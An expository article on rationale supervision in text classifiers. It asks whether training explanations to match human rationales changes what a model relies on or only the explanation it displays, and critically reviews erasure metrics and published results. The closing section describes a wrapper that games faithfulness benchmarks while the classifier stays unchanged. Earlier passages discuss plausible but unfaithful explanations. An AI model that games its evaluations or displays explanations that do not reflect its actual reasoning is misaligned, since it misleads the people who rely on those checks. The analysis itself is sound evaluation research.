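# Testing whether rationale supervision changes what a model relies on or only the explanation it displays

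## What rationale supervision trains, and what it may leave unchanged

Rationale supervision is a method of training text classifiers, which are programs, today usually neural networks, that assign labels to texts, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for a social media post. In ordinary training, the network receives texts with their correct labels. Rationale supervision adds human rationales, the words in a text that a person marked as the reason for its label. The network then learns to predict the label and to produce an explanation, a score for every word, that resembles what the person marked. Papers also call the method explanation regularisation, or attention regularisation when the scores are attention weights.

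Researchers took up rationale supervision because classifiers often learn patterns that hold only by accident in their training data. They hope that a network trained on reasons as well as labels will base its decisions on the words that matter, and so perform better on texts from other sources. Training may achieve this, or it may change only the scores displayed as an explanation and leave the basis for the decisions unchanged.

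Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, illustrate the method with the film review "I hate this movie", which is labelled negative and has the word "hate" as its rationale. If reviewers in some training collection mostly wrote "movie" when they disliked what they had seen and "film" when they liked it, a classifier could predict "negative" from "hate", "movie" or both, and its accuracy on that collection would hardly show which it used.

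Real rationales vary in how much of the text they cover. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, report that rationales cover 46 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a standard set of film-review snippets and 19 per cent in a set of hateful and offensive posts. Annotators also disagree about which tokens to mark. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, kept a token in the rationale if at least half of the annotators had marked it.

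### The joint loss

Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

L = L_label + λ L_expl

The label loss, L_label, depends on the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. It is low whenever the network gives "negative" a high probability for the example review, regardless of which words led to it. The explanation loss, L_expl, depends on the human rationale and the output of an explainer, a method that scores each token by its importance to the prediction. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

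Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, use the mean absolute difference as the explanation loss. With "hate" as the only marked word, the target for the review is (0, 1, 0, 0). A network whose explainer scores the four words 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, with most of the weight on "movie", has a loss of 0.4. Scores of 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05 reduce the loss to 0.075. Other papers use squared error or a distance between probability distributions, and some soften the target. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' version, the target is 0.48 for "hate" and 0.17 for each of the other words.

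Neither penalty measures what would happen to the prediction if the reviewer had left out "hate". The explanation loss affects the network's decisions only to the extent that the explainer's scores reflect them, so the choice of explainer matters a great deal.

### Explainers that read one layer, and explainers that follow the whole computation

An explainer can serve in training only if the explanation loss has a usable gradient and the scores are cheap to compute. Ferreira and colleagues supervise three:

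- **Top-layer attention.** Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language, rebuilds the vector at every token position as a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions; this explainer reports the weights in the last layer for the position from which the network reads off the label.
- **Attention rollout.** This explainer multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together, with an allowance for the part of each vector that bypasses the mixing.
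- **Input times gradient.** This explainer multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector, ∇f(x)·x, which estimates how much the token contributed to the score.

Top-layer attention is a local explainer because it reads a single layer. Rollout and input times gradient are global because they follow the computation from the input words upwards. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a vector may already contain information from other words by the time it reaches the layer where attention is read. If the top-layer vector at the position of "hate" holds a good deal of information from "movie", a high weight on that position is a poor guide to the influence of the word "hate". The training signal also differs. Ferreira and colleagues show that the gradient of a loss on rollout contains a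 term that runs down through the attention weights of every lower layer, which is absent from the gradient of a loss on top-layer attention.

The supervised explainer is the one the loss trains, and its scores are the explanation displayed to the user. Every other explainer is unsupervised for that model, including popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by running the classifier on many altered copies of a text.

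### Reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

Reliance is how much the model's output changes when someone changes or removes given tokens. For the example review, one measure of reliance on "hate" is

p(negative | "I hate this movie") − p(negative | the same review without "hate").

The definition is based on an intervention, so it needs no explainer and applies even to a model that offers no explanations. Statisticians use the word in much the same way. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures a model's reliance on a variable by shuffling that variable's values in the input. That measure averages over a dataset, whereas the formula above concerns one text. With text, the result also depends on how the input is edited. Deleting a word can leave an unnatural sentence such as "I this movie", and part of the change in the output may come from that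 unnaturalness.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In work on rationale supervision, plausibility usually means agreement with the human rationale. If the example classifier relies on "movie", an explanation that highlights "movie" is faithful but looks wrong to a reader, while one that highlights "hate" is plausible but misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and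 none would pass a strict test.

A cosmetic change alters the displayed explanation without a matching change in what the model relies on. It makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful, and it leaves the model's decisions unchanged.

### How attention can move while the output stays the same

Take a single set of attention weights α₁, …, αₙ in the top layer. They add up to 1, and they mix the value vectors v₁, …, vₙ, one for each token position. Suppose the lower layers have already gathered the same summary of the review, h, at every position, so that every value vector equals h. Then

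α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ = α₁h + α₂h + … + αₙh
= (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)h = h.

The output does not depend on the weights, so training can shift them from "movie" to "hate" without changing the prediction. The explanation loss falls while the label loss stays the same, so the total loss falls. If the lower layers built h mainly from "movie", deleting "movie" has the same effect on the prediction as it had before the shift.

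When words have identical value vectors, attention can shift between them without changing the output, but their key vectors must still differ. A transformer computes attention weights by comparing a query vector with each position's key vector, so positions with identical keys would get equal weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes this requirement in its definition, which counts an alternative set of weights only if the network's own query and key computation could produce it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) had shown that long texts do not need identical values. Once a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions (64 in the widely used BERT model), some value vectors are combinations of others, and infinitely many weightings generally give the same output. A four-word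 review is too short for this and needs duplicate values.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. On film-review snippets, the average cosine similarity between the hidden vectors and their mean was 0.68, against 0.25 for vectors pointing in random directions, and shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions little. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) had already reported many texts where scrambling sharply peaked attention made little difference. Medical notes about diabetes were an exception. Scrambling did alter predictions of the positive class there, probably because a few words in those notes are decisive. None of these networks was trained with rationale supervision, so the experiments show that attention can often change with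 little effect on predictions, but not how much rationale supervision changes it in this way.

### What a test has to tell apart

After training with the joint loss, a developer may face any of four situations.

| Outcome | Displayed explanation | Reliance on "hate" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance moved to the rationale | normally closer to the rationale | higher | may rise or fall |
| Only the display moved | closer to the rationale | as before | as before |
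| The extra loss acted as general regularisation | often closer to the rationale | as before, or changed for unrelated reasons | higher |
| Nothing moved | as before | as before | as before |

Almost any added constraint can stop a network from memorising its training data, an effect called general regularisation. The network may then classify new texts better even if the constraint carries no useful information. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that supervision with randomly chosen tokens often improved accuracy about as much as supervision with human rationales. Improvements in the displayed explanation and in accuracy can therefore be unconnected, and seeing both does not establish that the model classifies better because it now uses the right words.

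Accuracy can also mislead by falling when rationale supervision has worked. If "movie" predicts the label in the training collection, a model that stops using the word, as its developers intended, will do worse on test reviews from the same collection.

Rationale supervision can have almost no effect. When Ferreira and colleagues supervised attention rollout with the ordinary joint loss, its agreement with human rationales went from 27.9 to 28.7 on a scale of 100. When they supervised top-layer attention instead, its score rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while the scores of the explainers they had not supervised hardly changed. Mixed results are also possible, and probably common. For example, a model's reliance on the word "hate" may grow a little while the displayed explanation changes a lot.

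### Why agreement with the rationale cannot decide

The most common evidence that rationale supervision works is that the model's displayed explanations match human rationales better than before. But the explanation loss trains this match. The match improves whether the model comes to rely on the rationale or only the displayed explanation changes, so the improvement cannot show which of the two happened.

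A match on reviews the network never saw in training shows that it has learned to locate opinion words in unfamiliar text, but not that it relies on them. It can put attention on "hate" and still base its decision on "movie". There is a reasonable argument that learning to find the rationale should also lead the network to rely on it, since the same layers serve both purposes and features that help find the rationale are also available for predicting the label. But this is a conjecture about training, and confirming it requires measuring reliance.

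Ferreira and colleagues call a change in the supervised explainer necessary but not sufficient for showing that what the model relies on has changed. "Necessary" is a little strong when the explainer is attention. If attention weights can change without affecting the output, the lower layers can also come to rely on different words without changing the top-layer weights.

Researchers still infer what a model relies on from the explanation it displays. Eilertsen and colleagues raised the weight of the explanation loss from 0 to 100, and the overlap between highlighted tokens and rationales rose from 0.019 to 0.572 while classification performance barely changed. They concluded that their model learns to "focus on the same textual evidence" as the annotators. Yet in their main comparison, deleting the highlighted tokens lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.417, less than the 0.447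 drop for a BERT model trained without attention supervision.

The problem also occurs in image classifiers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained classifiers on images with planted shortcuts, such as a colored square that correlated with the label. Training losses that act on the explanation increased the share of the explanation that fell on the marked object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Masking out the background, which uses the same human annotation but changes the training images, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

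### An early study of the display

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people to judge the explanations of two networks they had trained on 1,800 film reviews. One network learned from human rationales which sentences to weight heavily, while the other learned its sentence weights from the labels alone. On 200 test reviews, the network trained with rationales was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 88.5 per cent, a difference of three reviews.

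Crowd workers saw two copies of each of the 166 reviews that both networks classified correctly. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one network weighted most heavily, and the workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. They preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43 per cent of the reviews and the other network's for 20 per cent, and judged the rest equal. In one favorable review, for example, the supervised network gave the most weight to "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the other network gave the most weight to a sentence describing the restrictive society in which the story takes place.

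This is good evidence that rationale supervision produces explanations people find better, which is what Strout and colleagues set out to learn. The workers saw highlighted sentences and a label, so they could not know what either network would have predicted without those sentences. If supervision had changed only the displayed explanation, the network could have earned the same votes. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the study as a case where plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed.

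The network's design gives some support to a stronger reading. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace introduced it in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) and trained it in two steps instead of with the joint loss. It first learned to recognise rationale sentences, then to classify whole reviews from a sum of sentence vectors, each multiplied by the estimated probability that the sentence was a rationale. They wrote that the top-scoring sentences are "by construction" the ones the model relied on most. Since the network encodes each sentence separately, no shared summary of the review can spread across the vectors, which makes the equal-vectors escape much harder than in a transformer. But a sentence's effect on the label depends on its vector as well as its weight, and in a review of about 32 sentences, many small contributions can outweigh three large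 ones. Strout and colleagues could have tested the claim by deleting the three highlighted sentences and running the classifier again, but they did not.

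## Deleting tokens before and after supervision

The most direct check on a highlighted word is to delete it and run the classifier again. Researchers usually report the result as two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as defined in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Both scores measure how much the model's confidence depends on a chosen set of tokens. What the scores show about rationale supervision depends on who chose the tokens.

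### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be a text, r the highlighted tokens, and x∖r the text that remains when the experimenter deletes them. Let j be the class the model predicts for the full text, and m(·)ⱼ the probability it gives that class. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

High comprehensiveness means the model lost confidence without the highlighted tokens. Sufficiency measures the confidence lost when only the highlighted tokens remain, so a low score is good. A score of zero means the highlighted tokens alone leave the model as confident as the full text did, and a negative score means they leave it more confident. Papers differ on the sign. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the loss of confidence from 1, so a sufficiency of 0.2 in the formula above becomes 0.8.

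Attention, LIME and most other explainers score every token, so the experimenter must decide how many to delete. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues delete as many top-scoring tokens as the human rationales contain on average. They also average the results of deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Deleting many tokens tends to lower the model's confidence whichever tokens they are, so a random ranking is a useful baseline. On film reviews, the averaged comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random rankings, 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. All three rankings were applied to the same trained model, so the differences come only from the rankings. Attention nevertheless agreed better with the human rationales than LIME did.

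An experimenter can replace words with a mask symbol instead of removing them. Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency both ways and found that the dataset averages correlated at 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia, a left-to-right model. Either way, the model receives a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

### Whose tokens to delete

Deleting the tokens that a model highlights tests whether the tokens in its displayed explanation matter to that model. A supervised and an unsupervised model will usually highlight different tokens, so their scores come from different deletions. Deleting the same human rationale from both models' inputs, regardless of which tokens each model highlights, tests whether supervision changed what the model relies on.

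Suppose that before supervision, a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for "I hate this movie", 0.50 without "hate" and 0.65 without "movie". Its explanation highlights "movie", an irrelevant cue. The table compares this model with two possible results of supervision.

| | Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness of the highlight | Drop without "hate" | Drop without "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
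| Before supervision | movie | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Only the display moved | hate | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Reliance moved too | hate | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The middle row has the same model as the top row, but comprehensiveness rises from 0.25 to 0.40 because the highlight now falls on the word that matters more. A paper could correctly report that supervision made the explanations more faithful, but not that it taught the model to use the word, since the fixed-token test shows no change for either word. In the bottom row, by contrast, the drop for "hate" grows and the drop for "movie" nearly disappears.

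A cosmetic change can also lower comprehensiveness. If the two drops had been reversed, so that the model relied more on "movie" than on "hate", moving the highlight to "hate" would have lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.25. Comprehensiveness can therefore rise, fall or stay the same even though the model has not changed.

### Hate speech classifiers with and without supervised attention

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified each hateful or offensive label, about 5.5 tokens in an average post of 23. Mathew and colleagues trained two kinds of network, each with and without supervised attention. One was a BiRNN, which reads the text word by word in both directions and has a single attention layer on top, and the other was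 BERT, where they supervised the last layer. To compute comprehensiveness, they deleted the five tokens that attention or LIME ranked highest in each model.

Eilertsen and colleagues reprint these results beside those of their own method, which supervises one of BERT's attention heads. The heads run in parallel, and each computes its own set of attention weights. The second column below gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when attention ranks every rationale token above every non-rationale token.

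| Model | Match of attention with rationales | Comprehensiveness, attention's tokens | Comprehensiveness, LIME's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, unsupervised | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| BiRNN, supervised | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.343 |
| BERT, unsupervised | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.436 |
| BERT, last layer supervised | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.500 |
| BERT, one head supervised | 0.753 | 0.417 | not reported |

The BiRNN is the clearer case because its attention moved much closer to the human rationales while the comprehensiveness of the highlighted tokens stayed almost level. The new highlights therefore matter to the supervised network about as much as the old ones mattered to the unsupervised network. The network may have come to rely on the rationale tokens as its attention moved to them. But what it relies on could equally be unchanged, if the rationale tokens had always mattered about as much as the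 tokens its attention used to highlight.

For BERT, supervision lowered the match between attention and rationales from 0.778 to 0.626, even though the explanation loss rewards a closer match. Mathew and colleagues note the fall but do not explain it, and it is odd because they also report that a heavier explanation loss improved the match. Attention's comprehensiveness fell slightly too, from 0.447 to 0.424. By these measures, the explanation became both less plausible and less faithful, so this is not an example of an explanation gaining plausibility while losing faithfulness.

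After supervision, LIME's comprehensiveness for BERT rose from 0.436 to 0.500. Because LIME estimates which tokens influence a given model, the rise suggests that the supervised model depends more heavily on its few most influential tokens, so something in the model probably changed. But the match between LIME's explanations and the human rationales fell from 0.747 to 0.722, which gives no sign that the added dependence was on the words people had marked.

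Comparing explainers within a model is safer than comparing them between models, because both start from the same confidence on the full text. In BERT, the tokens identified by attention mattered slightly more than LIME's without supervision, by 0.011, but less with it, by 0.076. In the BiRNN, LIME's lead grew from 0.030 to 0.062. So in both networks, supervised attention was worse than unsupervised attention, relative to LIME, at finding the tokens the model depended on. These are single figures for each model, and the BiRNN's change is small enough to be chance.

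The method of Eilertsen and colleagues changed the displayed explanation far more, as measured by IoU F1. This measure counts a highlight as correct when the tokens it shares with the rationale make up more than half of all the tokens in either. Their model scored 0.539, compared with 0.130 for the unsupervised BERT of Mathew and colleagues. But it scored slightly lower on the table's ranking measure, 0.753 against 0.778. Part of the IoU F1 gain may therefore come from how scores are converted into highlights, since a ranking that already puts rationale tokens near the top can still yield highlights that overlap poorly with the rationale.

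In the comparison noted earlier, a fourfold increase in overlap brought no increase in how much the highlighted tokens mattered. Comprehensiveness was 0.417 (with a standard deviation of 0.019 over five training runs) for the supervised model, against 0.447 for the other model. This cannot show whether reliance on the rationale grew, because different tokens were deleted for each model. It also does not isolate the effect of supervision, because the 0.447 comes from another group's training run and from attention in the last layer, while the supervised head is in an earlier layer. The like-for-like baseline would be the same head in a model trained with λ = 0. Eilertsen and colleagues report the overlap for that baseline, but not its comprehensiveness.

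Another of their results is more consistent with a cosmetic change than they suggest. When they supervised each of the twelve heads in one layer in turn, overlap was always between 0.528 and 0.551, and classification performance was almost the same. They take this as evidence that the method is robust. But if nearly any head can learn to mark the rationale without hurting classification, marking it may require little change in how the classifier decides. This result is inconclusive, because every version of the model could also have changed what it relies on by a similar amount.

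Their Portuguese experiment has a wider gap between plausibility and comprehensiveness. The supervised model's highlights overlapped more with the rationales (0.716) than LIME's highlights for an unsupervised model of the same type did (0.586). But the supervised model's highlights scored only 0.454 on comprehensiveness (standard deviation 0.114), against 0.909 for LIME's. Deleting the more human-looking highlights therefore affected the supervised model about half as much as deleting LIME's affected the unsupervised one. Again, both the models and the deleted tokens differ.

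### Why confidence limits comparisons between models

Comprehensiveness is a difference between probabilities, so a model that starts with less confidence has a lower maximum score. Eilertsen and colleagues print the outputs for a hateful post that likens refugees to rabid foxes. Both models wrongly called it offensive, the unsupervised one with a probability of 0.90 and the supervised one with 0.60. Deletion could lower the unsupervised model's probability by as much as 0.90 and the supervised model's by no more than 0.60, regardless of what either model relied on.

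The probability a model gives to an empty text also affects sufficiency scores. Carton and colleagues describe a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia that predicts "no attack" when it receives no words. Annotators marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", and this empty rationale had a near-perfect sufficiency of 0.971 on the paper's reversed scale because "no attack" was the model's default answer.

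Their remedy is to divide comprehensiveness by the null difference, the drop in confidence from the full text to an empty one:

normalised comprehensiveness = [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ] / [m(x)ⱼ − m(∅)ⱼ]

In another invented example, removing the rationale lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.50 in an unsupervised model and from 0.75 to 0.45 in a supervised one. Both models give 0.30 for an empty text. The raw drop is smaller in the supervised model (0.30 rather than 0.40), which would suggest weaker reliance on the rationale. But dividing each drop by the difference between the model's starting confidence and its empty-text confidence gives a normalised score of 0.67 for both (0.40/0.60 and 0.30/0.45). This correction removes differences in starting confidence and in the default answer, but it does not make the two models' probabilities comparable at every point in between.

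Carton and colleagues also deleted the same tokens for every model, although they were comparing kinds of model, not the effects of supervision. They removed human rationales from the inputs of logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the two simpler methods. Deleting fixed tokens can therefore reveal large differences between models, though Carton and colleagues warn against interpreting such differences without normalisation.

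RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating in later passes. Two snapshots from the same ordinary training run can therefore differ in how much they seem to rely on the rationale. Without several runs of each model, a difference of 0.03 between a supervised and an unsupervised model could be due to chance.

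Deletion can also miss real reliance when a text repeats itself. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, annotators marked only one, and deleting it lowered the model's confidence by 0.001 because the other attack was enough. The same may happen in a long film review that condemns the film many times. A model could learn to use every marked phrase and still lose little confidence when they are deleted.

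A careful fixed-token comparison would therefore need several supervised and unsupervised models that differ only in λ. For each test text that all the models classify correctly, the experimenter would delete the human rationale and record the normalised drop in each model's score for the correct class. Deleting an equal number of unmarked tokens would show how much of the drop comes from shortening the text. If supervision makes models rely more on the rationale, it should increase the drop from deleting the rationale by more than it increases the drop from deleting unmarked tokens.

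### An early test of supervised attention

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) asked early on whether supervised attention points to the words a model uses. Given a sentence with a source and a target, their LSTM classifiers predicted the source's attitude toward or effect on the target. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the source is socialized medicine, the target is Medicare and the rationale is "hurt". The model attended to the target without supervision and to "hurt" with it.

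To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and found the word whose loss most reduced the model's confidence. They then ranked the words by attention and counted how many they had to look at before reaching that word. On a corpus about who helps or harms whom, the average count for correct predictions fell from 8.46 without supervision to 2.02 with it. Just 100 rationales reduced it to 2.06. Accuracy on the same corpus rose from 80.4 to 88.7 per cent.

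This is good evidence that supervision made the displayed explanation more faithful, but weaker evidence that it changed what the model relies on. The count would also fall if the model had always relied on "hurt" and supervision had only moved attention to that word. The supervised model does seem to rely on the rationale. In order of attention, it took an average of 1.55 words to reach a rationale word and 2.02 to reach the most influential word. Only one word in a sentence can rank first, so the two were probably often the same word. For the unsupervised model both counts were about 8, too high to tell whether the two were the same. Comparing the most influential word in each sentence before and after supervision would have shown whether the model's reliance changed.

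Results on MPQA, a corpus of opinions in news text, were quite different. Crowd workers judged the supervised attention the better explanation in 34.7 per cent of comparisons and the unsupervised attention in 18.0 per cent, with the rest tied. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent. But the most influential word ranked only about seventeenth in the supervised model's attention, and the words ranked above it held 69 per cent of the attention, more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

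Zhong and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rationales, which are longer in this corpus and include filler such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Their loss spreads the target attention evenly across all marked words, so it trains the model to attend to "over" as much as to "dissatisfaction". That may be part of the explanation, but a few filler words would lower a decisive word's rank by only a few places. An average rank of seventeen suggests that the decisive word was often outside the highlighted phrase.

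### Whether sufficient rationales make better training material

Kamp and colleagues tested whether training a model to attend to a human rationale is especially useful when the rationale alone is enough for a confident prediction. Using four models and fourteen versions of six tasks, they measured this sufficiency in ordinarily trained models, then added an attention loss and recorded the change in classification performance.

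Sufficiency did not reliably predict the gains. For BERT, gains tended to be larger where sufficiency was lower (better), as expected, but this correlation (r = −0.49) was based on six tasks and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent. The gains also varied widely. In recognising arguments on topics not covered in training, supervision multiplied BERT's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 1.14 and Pythia's by 0.93.

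Kamp and colleagues found a stronger pattern among individual texts, opposite to the one they expected. The model tended to make correct predictions on texts with high sufficiency scores, meaning those where it lost much of its confidence when given only the rationale. In the argument task, BERT's predictions were right when the score was above 0.5 and wrong when it was below −0.5. The researchers conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the surrounding context more than the value of the rationale.

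Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Their illustration of the score uses the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. With two classes, if that probability is more than 0.5 higher on the full text than on the rationale, it must exceed 0.5 on the full text, so the full-text prediction is correct. If it is more than 0.5 lower, that prediction must be wrong. The extremes would look this way whether or not the context carried useful information.

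In an additional analysis that bears more directly on reliance, Kamp and colleagues computed the sufficiency of the same human rationales before and after attention supervision, for BERT and Pythia. They argue that sufficiency should have moved towards zero if the models had learned to decide from the rationales. Instead, the scores after supervision were farther from zero, more variable, or both. This fixed-token comparison is evidence against the view that supervision made the rationales sufficient for a decision on their own. It does not rule out a smaller shift, since a model could lose more confidence than before when "hate" is missing and still need the rest of the sentence to make a confident prediction.

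### When the criteria disagree

Even for one fixed model, the choice of criterion can determine which explanation looks more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small constructed model. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they use infidelity (lower is better), the average squared error when an explanation's scores are used to predict how much the output will change.

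The model has four input features. Its output for the full input is 1.00, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three explanations of this output each highlight two features.

| Explanation | Highlighted features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
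| A | 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.064 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.070 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. A has zero infidelity because its scores exactly equal the drops in output from removing each of the four features alone. C scores best on comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing either one lowers the output only slightly, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. B preserves the most confidence when only its two features remain.

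If supervision changes the displayed explanation from A to C without changing the model, comprehensiveness improves from 0.70 to 0.95 and sufficiency improves from 0.95 to 0.70, but infidelity gets worse. A study would record a clear success if it reported only the two deletion scores, and a failure if it reported only infidelity. This can happen even if nobody tuned the training to raise the scores, although such tuning is also possible.

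Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to what people take an explanation to mean. Highlighting a word may mean that the prediction depends on it, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. They argue that the intended use must determine which meaning matters. A developer who wants a classifier to stop using "movie" cares about dependence, so the relevant measurement is how much confidence the model loses when "movie" is deleted. After supervision, the model might predict more confidently from "hate" alone than it did before, which would improve sufficiency, while deleting "movie" from the full review still lowered its confidence by 0.25.

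## How erasure scores can rise without a change in reliance

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also called erasure scores, both depend on a classifier's outputs for fragments such as "I this movie" or the single word "hate". Training can change those outputs without changing the classifier's outputs for real reviews.

Suppose a classifier has learned to be less confident when a sentence looks ungrammatical. Deleting "hate" will lower its confidence a lot, but so will deleting almost any other word, and rewriting the review as "I watched this movie" might lower it only a little. Users submit complete texts, so a developer wants to know whether the reliance also appears when the edited text is something a person could have written.

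### Why outputs for fragments are partly arbitrary

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of training BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explaining each judgement by replacing the word with the mask symbol. The symbol never occurred in the training data, so the model's output for it depends on the network's random starting values and on settings such as the strength of regularisation. A word that scores 0.95 for "negative" appears to contribute 0.05 if the mask symbol scores 0.90, but 0.45 if the symbol scores 0.50.

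An older objection, which Hase and colleagues trace to Hooker and colleagues (2019), is that when deleting words lowers accuracy, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the resulting input. Hase and colleagues think this objection misidentifies the problem for a single trained model, since the deletion did cause the drop. They see the problem as a mismatch with what people expect, which is that a word's score reflects what the model learned about it from data, when the score partly reflects accidents of training.

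Models trained with and without rationale supervision can therefore differ in their arbitrary responses to fragments as well as in what they learned. Carton and colleagues proposed dividing erasure scores by the drop in confidence on an empty text, but this does not remove the difference, because an empty text is also unfamiliar to the models.

### A detector in front of an unchanged classifier

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a system to test how far erasure scores can move while the classifier stays the same. It works in three steps.

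1. Start with a trained classifier and an explainer, and highlight the top 10 per cent of tokens in every training text. This gives three inputs per text: the whole text, the highlighted tokens alone, and the remainder without them.
2. Train a second BERT network, the case detector, to recognise which kind of input it has received. For the two kinds of fragment, it must also identify the label that the classifier gave the whole text. With two labels there are five cases.
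3. Wrap the classifier in a program that consults the detector first. A whole text goes to the original classifier. For highlighted tokens from a text with label y, the program outputs a probability of 1 for y. For a remainder from such a text, it outputs 0 for y and 1 for some other label.

In their illustration, a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "I like this movie. The acting is great." and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second probability to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum possible when the first probability is 0.7.

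Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. Let c be the confidence on the whole text, a the confidence on the highlighted tokens alone and b the confidence on the remainder. Then

comprehensiveness + reversed sufficiency = (c − b) + (a − c) = a − b.

Adding comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency cancels the starting confidence c, leaving a − b, which cannot exceed 1 because a and b are probabilities. A perfect detector reaches that limit with a = 1 and b = 0, scoring c on comprehensiveness and 1 − c on reversed sufficiency. A confident classifier therefore has most to gain on comprehensiveness.

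The table gives the results on film reviews. Integrated gradients is an explainer that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text.

| Source of highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both scores, original | Sum of both scores, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
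| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

F1 on whole reviews was 92.4 in every row because the wrapper passes those reviews to the same classifier. Random highlights contain no information about the classifier, yet they scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. (Hsia and colleagues print identical figures for random highlights on a second dataset, BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier's confidence was already 85.8 per cent on the highlighted tokens alone.

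The detector was right about 85 to 94 per cent of the time on film reviews, depending on the explainer. This accuracy undermines the usual reading of a high comprehensiveness score, which is that the evidence for the label has been removed. To lower the probability of the correct class, the detector has to infer the class of the whole review from the remaining text. The wrapped system therefore scores well because the remaining text still contains enough evidence to predict the label.

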